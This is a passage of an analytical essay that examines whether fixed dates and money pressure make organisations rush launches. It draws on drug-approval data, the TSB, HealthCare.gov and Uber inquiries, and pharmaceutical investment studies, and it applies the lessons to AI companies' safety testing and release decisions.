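The researchers also considered whether regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more likely than others to have an unusual chemical structure or to be the first to act on a particular target in the body, and they had not spent longer under review. These checks make a deliberate backlog of complex drugs less likely, but a chemically ordinary drug can still have ambiguous trial results.

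Companies might instead time their applications to get a lenient December review. A company that wanted a December decision would apply in February for a standard drug or in June for a priority one. Cohen and colleagues used US application dates from after 1998 to calculate when each drug would have been approved if the FDA had taken exactly its allotted time. These expected dates showed no surge in December, and drugs due that month had, if anything, slightly fewer reports of harm than other drugs. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because it suggests that the problem arises during the review and not from the drugs that companies submit.

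Harm also rose with the size of the rush. Regulators approved more drugs in December when they had approved relatively few earlier in the year. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each drug approved that month had about 10% more adverse event reports.

The holiday evidence is weaker than it first appears. Lunar New Year isn't a national holiday in the United States, so it should make no difference to drug approvals there. US drugs approved in the week before it showed no significant difference in all adverse events combined, but they had significantly more reports of deaths (about 67% more) and serious harm (66% more) than other drugs. It's unlikely that FDA reviewers were rushing to finish approvals before Lunar New Year, so something other than haste can produce gaps of this size. An average week of the year contains only about 64 of the US approvals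 in the sample, so a few unusual drugs could change the results a lot. The December results are more trustworthy because that group has about 500 approvals.

### Counting the deaths

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed December reviews lead to at least 1,400 deaths a year in the US and EU. They start with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse event reports for a typical drug. A 20% increase in reports for these drugs adds roughly 18,500 a year, and about 7.6% of US reports involve a death, which gives the figure of 1,400. Under other assumptions, the estimate reaches 9,000 deaths. At $885,000 per life, a low value taken from government compensation payments, the annual loss is between $1.2 billion and $8 billion.

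They intended the low figure to be conservative. They assumed that regulators would have approved every one of these drugs anyway, only with better doses and warnings, and they left out injuries that didn't kill. But they also assumed that haste caused the whole 20% increase and that the drug caused each extra death reported, though people who take drugs for serious illnesses often die of the illness. Many real reactions, however, are never reported to the regulator. So the 1,400 is only a rough idea of the possible scale, and the true number could be much lower.

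Even if the deaths are real, faster approval may do more good than harm. A patient who gets an effective cancer drug in December instead of March may live because of it. If regulators are normally too cautious, some haste brings them closer to the right standard. Cohen and colleagues couldn't measure the benefits to patients, so they say the overall effect on welfare is unclear. But they point out that a regulator that is too cautious should relax its standards all year, not only before a holiday.

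### Two ways to reduce the rush

One remedy they propose is to smooth approvals over time. A regulator could, for example, approve no more drugs in a month than twice the average for the previous 11 months. This limit would do little in the United States, where an average December has about 1.95 times as many approvals as other months. It would matter more in the other countries, where the ratio is nearly three. Any cap also risks delaying a good drug just because the month's limit has been reached, and reviewers might respond by rushing approvals in November instead.

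The other remedy is a "holding tank", where drugs approved during a busy period would get one last review before reaching the market, perhaps in early January. Reviewers could still finish pending applications by the deadline, but a hasty decision would no longer be final. The delay would be short, but it might affect many drugs, since month-ends alone account for about 42% of US approvals. It would therefore make sense to start with December. The second review would probably work better if new people did it, since the original reviewers have already committed themselves to an answer.

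### From drugs to AI

The December surge is the most relevant finding for AI. Trained reviewers whose job is to protect patients apparently hurry to meet a date that nobody imposed on them, even without a competitor. AI companies have similar dates, such as the end of a quarter or the week before a holiday, and a launch is as easy to see as an approval. So it would be surprising if their safety staff didn't hurry too.

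Unlike a drug reviewer, an AI company sells the product it is judging. This probably makes it more tempted to hurry, although it also risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. In that respect it is more like a drug company deciding whether to advance its own product.

A rushed drug review also differs from rushed AI safety testing because the drug's trials are already over. Reviewers have less time to study the evidence, but it has all been collected. An AI company that shortens its safety tests may never collect some of the evidence. Those tests also often last weeks rather than months, so losing one week removes a much larger share of the work than it would in a drug review.

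Regulators' method of counting drug harms is the part of this comparison that applies least well to AI. Regulators gather reports on each drug for years, and researchers can compare hundreds of drugs for similar diseases. AI has no record as complete, and leading companies release only a few major models a year. If hurried AI releases caused 20% more harm than careful ones, as the December figures suggest for drugs, nobody could currently detect the difference by counting harms.

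## How did fixed dates contribute to failed launches?

The drug studies compare hundreds of decisions but can't show what people said to each other before making them. Inquiries into failed launches sometimes can, because investigators read emails and question staff. Three well-documented cases involve a British bank, an American government website and Uber's self-driving cars. A fixed date clearly cut into preparations at the bank and the website, but the evidence that a date mattered at Uber is much weaker.

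### How TSB set its date

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved the accounts of its roughly 5.2 million customers to a new computer system over a single weekend, and many of them then couldn't access their money. The most detailed description is the 2022 *Final Notice* from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety and soundness of British banks. TSB's board also commissioned a report from the law firm Slaughter and May and published it in 2019.

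After separating from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014, TSB still ran on Lloyds' computers, under a contract that could last until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save about £160 million a year by moving it to a version of Sabadell's system. Sabadell planned to finish the move by the end of 2017 and publicly announced that goal in November 2015. This internal deadline came from Sabadell's takeover plan, and nothing in the regulator's account suggests that a rival's plans affected it.

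TSB first planned the project "right-to-left", working backwards from the end date to see how long each step could take. It later made a plan that started from the work, but kept the same date. When the board approved the full schedule in March 2016, with the move set for 5 November 2017, TSB was already three months late in working out what the new system had to do. TSB was trying to build a new platform and move its customers to it in two years, when, according to the PRA, even building one in the UK in under three years was unprecedented.

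By September 2017, TSB was clearly going to miss the November date. A report to the board acknowledged that this date had been a "forcing mechanism" to make staff and suppliers work quickly, and had been based on very little information. Executives wanted to identify the remaining problems before setting the next date, so that they would set it only once. But nine days after that board meeting, TSB announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018. The board didn't approve a new plan until almost four weeks later.

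The new plan was also optimistic. In September, a consultancy had used the previous five months of results to estimate how long TSB's staff would need to finish checking that the system's functions worked. It expected this to take 23 weeks, until the end of February, even with a reduced list of tests. TSB's plan included slightly more tests than that list but scheduled nearly all of them to be finished by the end of December, about 15 weeks after the estimate. Forecasting from a project's own record is the usual remedy for the planning fallacy, but TSB adopted a schedule that contradicted the consultancy's forecast without analysing why its own assumptions were reasonable.

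### What TSB tested and what it left out

The table shows when TSB planned to finish its main tests and when it actually did.

| Question the test should answer | First plan | Second plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the functions work? | March 2017 | December 2017 | April 2018, with some functions postponed |
| Do they work with real customer data? | August 2017 | December 2017 | April 2018 |
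| Do they still work after later changes? | No separate phase | January 2018 | No separate phase |
| Is the system fast, secure and reliable with many users? | July 2017 | November 2017, with extra tests by March 2018 | 17 April 2018, the day before the board's decision |

TSB had planned to run these tests largely one after another. As the tests fell behind schedule, it ran more of them at the same time, which is risky because a repair made during one test can invalidate another that the system has already passed. Some tests with many users failed because the functions they needed weren't finished, and testers had to spend more time repeating them.

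TSB had planned a separate phase of regression testing to check whether repairs had side effects. The PRA found that TSB dropped this phase because there wasn't time before the April date, although staff did some of the same checks during other tests.

The omission that probably did most to disrupt online banking, testing only one of two data centres, had a different stated reason. The new system shared customers between the centres so that either could take over if the other failed. TSB planned to test both together under a heavy load, but some services were already running on the new system, and the test would have put cash machines out of action for three or four hours. TSB staff therefore accepted a proposal from SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary building the system, to test only one centre. They assumed that the two centres were set up identically, so if one could carry the load, two would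 manage it easily.

There were errors in how the two centres had been set up to work together. After the move, a customer might log in through one centre and have her next request sent to the other, which had no record of her login. She would then see a message that her session had expired. A test of one centre can't reveal this fault, because every request goes to the same place. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how banks treat customers, concludes that a test of both centres would probably have found the problem.

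The deadline less clearly caused this omission, since TSB was trying to protect live services, not save time. But TSB only faced the choice because it had no separate copy of the full system to test on. Its contract with SABIS had included plans for one, and TSB had promised to get one closer to the move. Instead, it used its available test system for extra rehearsals of the data transfer and put off the full copy until after the launch. Slaughter and May also found that the need to protect live services limited the testing, according to Tech Monitor. The date probably contributed indirectly, because with a later one TSB might have been able to finish the copy and test both centres without disrupting live services.

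### Why TSB's board went ahead

The board had plenty of warning. In July 2017 the PRA wrote that the growing pile of late work could put pressure on TSB to "cut corners". It raised concerns again in March 2018 and twice in April. On 10 April, none of the executives in charge of the bank's business areas had completed the required signed statement that their area was ready. The board still decided that day to tell Lloyds that TSB was leaving, which ended TSB's right to have a copy of the old system built as a fallback. TSB had a reserve date in May, but it had given up its main alternative before it knew that the new system was ready.

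The board approved the move on 18 April, after receiving a 972-page memo. Executives had received the final report on the heavy-load tests only the previous afternoon. The report disclosed that the tests had used only one data centre, but it identified no risk in that and predicted that the live system would perform better, with twice the capacity. The staff who had agreed to use one data centre considered the change purely technical, so they hadn't recorded the decision or taken it to the committee responsible for testing.

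TSB's former chief executive said that SABIS had "rolled the dice" and that the decision was kept from him and the board, according to Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019). He had an obvious interest in saying so. The regulators' findings support his claim that he and the board were not told, but they also show that TSB's own staff had accepted the proposal.

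The board could have asked other questions without knowing about the data centres. The PRA found that in October 2017 the board didn't sufficiently challenge whether the new plan was realistic, or establish why the old one had failed. In April 2018 directors noted that there had been no regression phase but didn't press the point. They also don't seem to have discussed a warning from the bank's risk reviewers that their review had only "limited coverage" of some of the testing. Executives had asked the reviewers to finish by 8 April, two weeks before the launch, partly because the staff answering their questions were so short of time.

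Slaughter and May was harsher, concluding that the board had lacked "common sense" and that the head of IT had made an "ill-judged" assessment that the bank was ready (Williams, 2019).

TSB (2019) disputed parts of the report. The board had seen nine successful rehearsals and partial launches, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers. It had also postponed the move once, by more than five months, and had always said it wouldn't go ahead until the bank was ready. This defence has some force, because the delay shows that the board wasn't simply ignoring its testers.

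But the first delay relieved the pressure only briefly. After the embarrassment of missing one date, TSB announced another, and in February 2018 Sabadell told investors that the move would happen on 21 April. TSB had also learned in January that it had to move by June to keep using its existing method of calculating how much capital it needed. By spring, a second postponement would probably have been harder than the first.

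Dependence on a few experts weakened the approval process. Discussions of the heavy-load tests were taking so long that in February 2018 TSB's executives agreed to let the IT department confirm which tests had taken place. The other departments then relied on that confirmation when they signed their own statements. The PRA warned that key-person risk can undermine a carefully designed set of checks, and that no single individual should hold all the expertise. TSB's experts hadn't left, so this isn't key-person risk in the narrow sense, but the same concentration of knowledge meant that few people outside IT could notice a mistake.

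### The cost of TSB's failure

When online banking failed, customers turned to the telephone lines and branches, which had faults of their own and couldn't cope with the numbers. The problems affected all 550 branches. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, TSB received 225,492 complaints in the following year, paid £32.7 million in redress, and didn't return to normal until 10 December 2018. The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. According to the Bank of England, the fines would have been £69.5 million if TSB hadn't settled.

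The PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, according to FX News Group's *UK regulator fines former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*. The law firm Freshfields writes that the regulator found, among other failings, that he hadn't adequately ensured the board understood the risks.

Sabadell's forecast savings give a rough idea of what waiting would have cost. If each month of delay postponed a twelfth of the £160 million, it would have cost about £13 million. The redress and fines alone come to about £81 million, the cost of about six months of delay. The board couldn't know that the launch would fail, so this doesn't prove that TSB should have waited that long. If the board had put the chance of such a failure at 20%, and three more months of work could have removed that risk, the delay would have cost £40 million to avoid an expected loss of £16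 million. Including customers' own losses, which the bank only partly covered, would make the case for delay considerably stronger.

The choice of date mattered more because the move was also nearly impossible to reverse. TSB had considered moving customers in stages, but thought this would be difficult and expensive and that Lloyds would resist it. According to Computer Weekly, IBM, which advised the board after the failure, described a similar project in which a bank opened its new system first to the project's own members, then to staff and then to selected customers. IBM (2018) cautioned that its views were preliminary because it had spent only three days with TSB. Still, a staged move would have exposed far fewer people to the session fault before somebody noticed it.

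### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov sells private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 to people in states that don't run their own marketplace. The US government had no competitor when it built the site, which opened on 1 October 2013 and immediately suffered outages and faults. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the US health department's watchdog, interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents to find out why.

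Congress required the new insurance marketplaces to operate by 1 January 2014 but left the health secretary to set the first enrolment period. The department therefore chose the October date itself and may have had a little room to open later. But the agency building the site, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), never seriously considered a delay.

Meanwhile, the work continued to change. In 2010 many of the department's leaders expected that as few as eight states would use the federal website, but by November 2015 the federal marketplace served 38. They repeatedly postponed the deadline for states to decide, and didn't know until early 2013 which ones would join. CMS also kept changing its policies and requirements during 2013, and every late decision left less time for the technical work.

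The inspector general considered the lack of a clear leader the most critical failure in the HealthCare.gov project. When the department moved the project to CMS in 2011, policy staff went to one division and technical staff to another, while a third managed the contracts. The main contractors had no clear leader either. Nextgov's *IG details fundamental flaws in HealthCare.gov IT acquisition* (2015) reports that people within CMS regarded CGI Federal as the lead contractor, but the company understood its role differently. While TSB had relied on too few people who understood its heavy-load tests, CMS seems to have had nobody with a full view of the project.

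Several organisations raised concerns in the months before the opening, but officials either didn't pass these warnings on in full or didn't act on them. By then the build was far behind schedule, and CMS was struggling to get a bare minimum of functions working. The health secretary or the head of CMS could presumably have asked for a postponement. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the agency pressed on mainly because its leaders and staff had become resistant to bad news and kept following the existing plan even as the problems got worse. The divided leadership probably made both habits harder to break, since an official who knew that one part was failing couldn't easily show that the whole launch should wait.

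Politics may also have discouraged a delay, which would have given the law's opponents an easy argument. Twenty-six states had sued the government over the law, and the House of Representatives voted more than 60 times in six years to change or repeal it. This explanation is only a plausible guess, however, and the inspector general doesn't list politics among the key causes of the breakdown.

CMS had the website working for large numbers of users within two months, and by the end of the first enrolment period 5.4 million people had chosen a plan. Staff and contractors began working as one team, with a named lead contractor, and focused on the most important functions. Before the second enrolment period, CMS tested the site extensively and held back new features that weren't ready.

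A two-month delay alone might not have prevented the failure. The repairs went quickly partly because the public breakdown had settled any argument about whether the project was in trouble. If CMS had quietly moved the opening to December and left the same people in the same divisions, it might have spent the extra time on the same failing plan. More time would have helped most if the project had also had a clear leader willing to hear how bad things were.

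### Uber's self-driving cars

Uber hadn't launched its self-driving system when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

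The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. But Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency if braking could only make a crash less severe, so it depended on the operator to take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

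Uber had removed or neglected several safeguards that might have helped. The car, a Volvo, came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. Uber said Volvo's system and its own weren't compatible at the time, according to Streetsblog USA. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, five months before the crash according to Bloomberg, cited by Streetsblog USA. The NTSB found that a new tablet display had made the operator's job simpler, but that losing the second person still increased the demands on the first and removed a layer of protection.

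Uber's own recordings probably contained the clearest available warning. On the night of the crash, a camera filmed the operator looking away from the road for long periods throughout the trip. Uber could have used such recordings to check whether operators were paying attention, but it rarely did.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It further cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests.

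Uber's managers could have stopped the road tests or kept the second operator, but the self-driving group had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, so it may have been nobody's job to insist that they do so. Nobody outside the company was likely to step in either, because Arizona had no process for approving such tests on safety grounds and submitting a safety assessment to the federal government was voluntary.

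It is much harder to show that a date was to blame. According to press reports, Uber's self-driving group was planning a demonstration for the company's new chief executive. That would have been an internal deadline, and a team that wanted to impress a new boss might well have hurried. But the NTSB doesn't mention such a deadline in its findings or its statement of probable cause. To connect the demonstration to the crash, an investigator would need to know when the team set the date and whether it then changed its safety arrangements to meet it. If Uber removed the second operator before anyone planned the demonstration, the demonstration can't explain that decision.

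Uber also had rivals. The Philadelphia Inquirer names Alphabet, Google's parent company, among those trying to transform transport. With one operator per car instead of two, the same staff can test twice as many cars at once. This change would equally suit a team preparing a demonstration, trying to catch up with Alphabet, or trying to spend less on wages. The crash is good evidence that a company can remove safeguards without properly assessing the risk, but it gives little indication of which pressure led Uber to do so.

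After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving. The company could evidently test its cars with these protections, even if they had once been inconvenient.

### The launches nobody investigates

Officials investigated these three projects because something had gone badly wrong. If TSB's system had worked on the Monday morning, regulators probably wouldn't have spent years finding out that the bank had dropped a phase of testing. Because of this selection, we can't tell from these inquiries how often rushed launches fail.

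Suppose 100 out of 1,000 launches fail, and investigators find that 80 of the 100 failed projects had been running late. To tell whether lateness made failure more likely, we would also need to know how many of the 900 successful projects were late.

| Share of successful projects that were late | Late projects that failed | Other projects that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
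| 40% | 80 of 440 (18%) | 20 of 560 (4%) |

Lateness makes no difference in the first row, while in the second, late projects fail about five times as often as on-time ones. The inquiries would be the same in both cases because they cover only the 100 failures. Since most software projects probably run late, an inquiry into almost any failure is likely to find a missed schedule.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that the data centres failed can search for every mention of them, but a TSB director with a 972-page memo had to guess which of many possible problems mattered, and had also heard about the successful rehearsals. Successful projects probably produce worried emails too, but people rarely go back to read them.

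Case studies are more useful for showing how a fixed date changes what people do than for estimating how much extra risk the average rushed project takes on, which remains unknown. TSB dropped its regression phase for lack of time, and that would still be true if many other banks had done the same without a failed launch.

A few successes appear in the inquiries, but only because failures followed. Before the main HealthCare.gov site, the health department built a simpler one for browsing insurance plans. The law required it by 1 July 2010, and a small team working "around the clock" finished it in about three months. It ran smoothly and had about 2 million visitors in its first year. Staff later told the HHS Office of Inspector General that this success may have led them to underestimate the much harder site that followed.

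Sabadell also had a good record, having moved seven banks onto its Spanish system before it bought TSB. Nothing suggests that it rushed those projects, but seven successes wouldn't prove that its method was safe. If each move had a one-in-ten chance of failing, all seven would succeed almost half the time.

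## Does a shortage of money make projects advance too soon?

Sabadell hurried TSB's move because it expected to save money, which isn't the same as being short of it. In a detailed study of cancer drugs, the companies that pushed the weakest drugs forward were small ones with plenty of cash, even though a start-up with six weeks of runway seems much more likely to cut corners than a large bank.

### When should a company stop?

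Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing on people between 1990 and 2002. A Phase I trial mainly checks a drug's safety, typically in fewer than 30 patients. Phase II also tests whether the drug works, in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III can involve thousands. Guedj and Scharfstein cite average costs of about $15 million, $24 million and $86 million for the three phases, so after Phase I and again after Phase II, the company has to decide whether the drug deserves a more expensive trial.

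Let p be the chance that the Phase II trial succeeds, X the expected payoff if it does, I the cost of the trial, and A the value of stopping now, for example by selling the drug. The company as a whole should go ahead only if:

p·X − I ≥ A

The manager who decides may also lose something personal by stopping, such as her job or the value of her years of expertise in that one drug. If continuing is worth b to her, she will go ahead whenever:

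p·X − I + b ≥ A

Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of success and would bring in $200 million (X) if it succeeded. The trial costs $24 million (I), and stopping would bring in $6 million (A). The company should stop, because the trial would lose $4 million on average. But if continuing also gives the manager a personal benefit worth $20 million (b), it is worth $16 million to her, so she starts the trial. She would do so for any drug with at least a 5% chance of success, although the trial is worthwhile for the company only if the chance is at least 15%.

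This difference should show up in a company's results. If its drugs' chances of success were spread evenly between 0 and 30%, the first rule would advance half of them, and 22.5% of those would succeed. The manager's rule would advance 83% of the drugs, and 17.5% of those would succeed.

Guedj and Scharfstein argue that b matters most in a company with one or two drugs, because a senior manager in a large company chooses among many drugs and has no special reason to prefer any of them. They also point out that b could stand for over-optimism. A manager who overrates her drug makes the same choice as one who fears for her job, though better evidence would more easily persuade the over-optimistic manager.

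Under the rule, a shortage of money holds projects back. If the company in the example has only $2 million, it must raise the other $22 million from investors. They should refuse, because they can expect the drug to return only $20 million. If the company has $30 million in the bank, it can go ahead without them. So among companies with few drugs, the rule predicts that the richer ones will advance weaker drugs.

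### Cash-rich companies and weak drugs

Guedj and Scharfstein counted a company as early-stage if its yearly revenue was no more than $30 million, and as short of cash if it held less than $30 million.

| Type of company | Drugs tested in Phase I | Entered Phase II within two years | Of those, entered Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Early-stage, little cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
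| Early-stage, plenty of cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

Early-stage companies with little cash behaved much like established companies. Early-stage companies with plenty of cash advanced three-quarters of their drugs, and only one of the 31 went on to Phase III. Their Phase II results were also the worst, with tumours shrinking in about 4% of patients, compared with 12% in established companies' trials.

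There is no sign that small companies were gambling on bigger prizes, which would have justified a lower p under the rule by raising X. Their drugs were no more novel than those of established companies, and adjusting for novelty and market size made no real difference. Early-stage companies' drugs that reached the market earned an average of $108 million in their third year, compared with $204 million for established companies' drugs. These sales figures are rough because only seven early-stage drugs got that far.

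Inexperience doesn't easily explain why the cash-rich companies did so much worse than the cash-poor ones. A company that has never developed a drug may run its trials badly, but both groups were new to drug development.

The rule doesn't explain everything in the table either. A cash-rich company that follows it should advance the same promising drugs as a poorer one, plus some weak ones, so about the same share of its original drugs should reach Phase III. But 1 of 41 did, compared with 7 of 55 for the cash-poor companies. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but the cash-rich companies may have started with worse drugs. Guedj and Scharfstein suggest that companies may raise more money when investors value the industry highly, and investors might well fund weaker science at such times.

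The claim that the problem stems from having only one product is also an interpretation, because the study sorted companies by revenue. Still, it fits the results better than the idea that companies hurry when they run out of money. A start-up with a single disappointing AI model is in a similar position to a company with a single disappointing drug. A large AI company could be too, if it has put most of its computing power into one flagship model.

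These companies still ran every required safety trial, but after finishing Phase I they accepted weaker evidence than an established company would have. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a company that runs all its planned safety evaluations but interprets ambiguous results favorably.

Outside partners don't seem to have restrained the early-stage companies. Over 60% of these companies' drugs had a partner at the time of the Phase I trial, often a large pharmaceutical company that helped pay for the work in return for the right to sell the drug. Drugs with a partner were about as likely to advance as those without one.

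### Buying a replacement in a hurry

Even large drug companies with many products and plenty of money seem to hurry after a setback. When a drug fails in Phase III, its developer loses years of expected sales. It can fill the gap by licensing a drug, which means buying the right to develop and sell another company's invention. In *Rushed Innovation*, Hermosilla (2021) asked whether companies license drugs too quickly after these failures.

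Licensing is normally slow. A large company may review several thousand candidates in a year and complete only a handful of deals. Its scientists and lawyers have to check the science and the patents, knowing that the seller understands the drug far better than they do. Negotiating the contract often takes most of a year or longer.

According to a summary by Hermosilla (2020), 20 of the largest pharmaceutical companies had about 400 Phase III failures between 2000 and 2015. In the year after a failure, a company's licensing roughly doubled. The drugs it licensed during that year were about 10% less likely to reach the market than those it licensed at other times.

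Companies can't choose when a trial fails, so the timing is close to random. That makes the comparison more convincing than one between hasty and patient companies, which would probably differ in many other ways. The size of the effect is less certain. *Reactive Outsourcing of Technological Innovations* (Hermosilla, 2018), which appears to be an earlier version of the same paper, used a different method and estimated that a failure raised the probability of licensing by nearly 50%. In that analysis only some companies, mostly the larger ones, reacted to a failure, and those most likely to react were also most likely to suffer from doing so.

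One of its examples is Pfizer, whose heart drug torcetrapib failed in 2006. The chief executive promised to put more emphasis on licensing, and five months later the company announced a deal for another cardiovascular drug.

Hermosilla had no systematic records of how companies prepared these deals, so he inferred from the dates that they were rushed. He suspects that hurried negotiators leave contract terms unsettled, which later causes disputes between the partners, and that the scientific checks may be weaker too. Companies may also knowingly accept a worse drug because a good one isn't available and an empty pipeline is expensive. More time would help with careless contracts, but it wouldn't help a company that had deliberately lowered its standard.

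Losing money they expected to earn seems to have been enough to make these companies advance projects too soon, even though none was near bankruptcy. If an expensive training run produced a model too weak to sell, an AI company might similarly rush to release a different one.

### Bonuses for progress

A company with no money problems can still give its managers a financial reason to hurry. Many drug companies base part of their executives' pay on goals such as the number of drugs that enter the next phase of development. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) reports that the share of companies in its sample with such goals rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. At those companies, the goals determined about a quarter of executives' variable pay. At Amgen in 2020, 10% of executives' annual incentive pay depended on advancing early drugs, and another 20% on important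 trials and regulatory filings.

Da Rin and colleagues compared drugs that a company had invented itself with those it had licensed. After companies began tying pay to drugs' progress through trials, their own drugs became less likely to succeed in Phase II relative to the licensed ones. The effect came largely from annual bonuses and much less from long-term share awards. An annual bonus works like an internal deadline, because a drug that enters its next trial in January doesn't count toward the previous year's bonus.

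The researchers found no similar harm in Phase I or Phase III, and a few of their estimates for those phases suggested an improvement. They think Phase II is different because the research team knows more about a drug's weaknesses at that point than senior management does. Drugs also fail most often in Phase II, with only about 29% getting through, so a manager who sends in a weak drug has a ready excuse if it fails. According to an industry analysis they quote, team members "may be praised for their perseverance" when such a project ends.

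Companies might have introduced the bonuses because their drugs were failing. To check this, Da Rin and colleagues followed companies for several years before and after the change. The gap between in-house and licensed drugs showed no clear trend beforehand and widened afterwards, while the licensed drugs' success rate stayed roughly the same. This makes reverse causation less likely, although companies may have changed other things about their research at the same time.

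Licensed drugs would be less prone to the problem because the company examines them more closely before buying them. The company also usually owes the inventor another payment each time a drug advances, so somebody in finance has a reason to ask whether the next trial is worthwhile. An AI company that pays bonuses for launching models lacks this built-in check because a launch brings in money.

### Why late projects are harder to stop

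People often put more into a failing project because of what they have already put in. This is called escalating commitment. In a 1976 laboratory study, Staw asked people to manage a hypothetical research project. They were more committed to it if they had chosen it themselves, and also if they had received bad news about it.

Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, looked for the same habit in more than 10,000 clinical trial projects that American companies started between 1985 and 2019. Companies have to publish when they expect a trial to end, so Guenzel and Liu could measure how late each one was. The average phase finished nearly a year late.

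A company was about four percentage points less likely to abandon a drug project after a delay that was one standard deviation longer, even though a long delay should not make the company keener on the drug. The usual rate of abandonment was 31%.

Companies might have learned something encouraging during the extra time. To rule this out, Guenzel and Liu used delays caused by crowding. When other companies start more trials in the same places, patients and staff become scarce, and a trial can run late for reasons unrelated to the drug. These delays had a similar effect, as did unexpected costs. When exchange rates moved against a company running trials abroad, it became slightly less likely to stop them.

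When Guenzel and Liu repeated the analysis with only companies that had more than ten drug projects, the effect was almost the same size, which qualifies the idea that the lack of a second product is what matters. A shortage of money did not explain the effect either. The effect was stronger when the chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price, perhaps because investors might take a cancelled drug as a bad sign about the company or its leader.

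It was also about twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the phase, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Companies don't replace their leaders at random, so the change of leader may not explain the difference. But if it does, losing a founder could sometimes make a project safer, because the successor has less to lose by admitting that it isn't working.

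Persistence wasn't clearly bad for patients. Drugs that reached the market because companies persisted had slightly more reports of harm, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Some of these drugs were for rare diseases with few existing treatments. The harm to other research was clearer, since companies that stuck with a delayed project started fewer new ones.

This would make running late even more dangerous for an AI developer, because the people reading the hurried test results may also be less willing to conclude that the model shouldn't be released.

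### When being short of money is dangerous

There is good evidence from other industries that a shortage of money can harm safety. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe.

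Badly run companies might both borrow too much and make unsafe products. But Kini and colleagues found the same relationship when an outside event reduced the cash flow of a whole industry. Companies with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls. They had presumably arranged most of those loans before they knew a crisis was coming, which makes it more plausible that the lack of money caused the recalls. A recall doesn't show that the company launched the product too early, though, because the company might have cut spending on materials or inspections years after the launch.

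This seems to contradict the cancer drug study, where cash-poor companies were more selective. The likely reason for the difference is that a Phase II trial uses up money, while selling a product brings it in. A drug company short of cash has to convince investors, who can look at the trial results, before it can take the next step. A manufacturer short of cash can spend less on safety without asking anyone, and its customers may not find out for years.

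Launching an AI model is usually more like selling a product. Running the model for users costs money, but the launch can also bring in subscriptions or unlock an investor's next payment. So a shortage of money, which Guedj and Scharfstein describe as holding projects back, would do little to delay an AI start-up's launch, and its managers could have strong reasons to launch before the money runs out.

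Suppose a start-up is worth 100 if it survives. Its new model has a 10% chance of a serious fault, which full testing would reduce to 1%. The fault would bankrupt the company and cause 1,000 in harm to other people. But the company will run out of money before testing is finished, and if it waits, it has only a 20% chance of finding new investors.

The owners get 90 on average if they launch now and about 20 if they wait, so they launch. Launching now also causes an expected harm of 100 to other people, which the owners won't have to pay for because a bankrupt company can't. Counting everyone's losses, launching now is worth −10 and waiting is worth about 18.

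Suppose a company with enough money for several years has the same model and would lose 5 by delaying. It gets 90 by launching now and 94 by waiting, so it finishes the tests even if it cares only about itself. The start-up in this example is as scrupulous as its richer competitor, but it has less to lose from a disaster because it will probably close anyway.

The example depends heavily on the chance of finding new money. If the start-up had a 95% chance of new investment, waiting would be worth about 94 to it as well. A founder who is honest with investors about a late safety test, and finds them willing to wait, may therefore remove most of the pressure, but some investors won't wait. Guedj and Scharfstein note that venture capitalists, who fund young companies in stages, may withhold money from a weak drug, or may push it into a later trial to make the company easier to sell on the stock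 market. Their data can't show which happens more often, because they left out privately owned companies.

### OpenAI's fundraising and its stock-market plans

OpenAI needs a great deal of money, but public reports from 2026 don't suggest that it was about to run out that year. The Paypers reports that it raised $122 billion in late March, in a deal that valued it at $852 billion. OpenAI also projected that it would spend $85 billion more than it earned in 2028, even if its sales doubled that year. At that rate, the $122 billion would last about 17 months, so the company has to keep persuading investors to fund it.

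A company can raise more money through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market. In May, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was aiming to list in the autumn. OpenAI filed confidentially in June. Its finance chief said "I want us to be ready" and pointed out that public markets are much bigger than private ones (Fortune, 2026).

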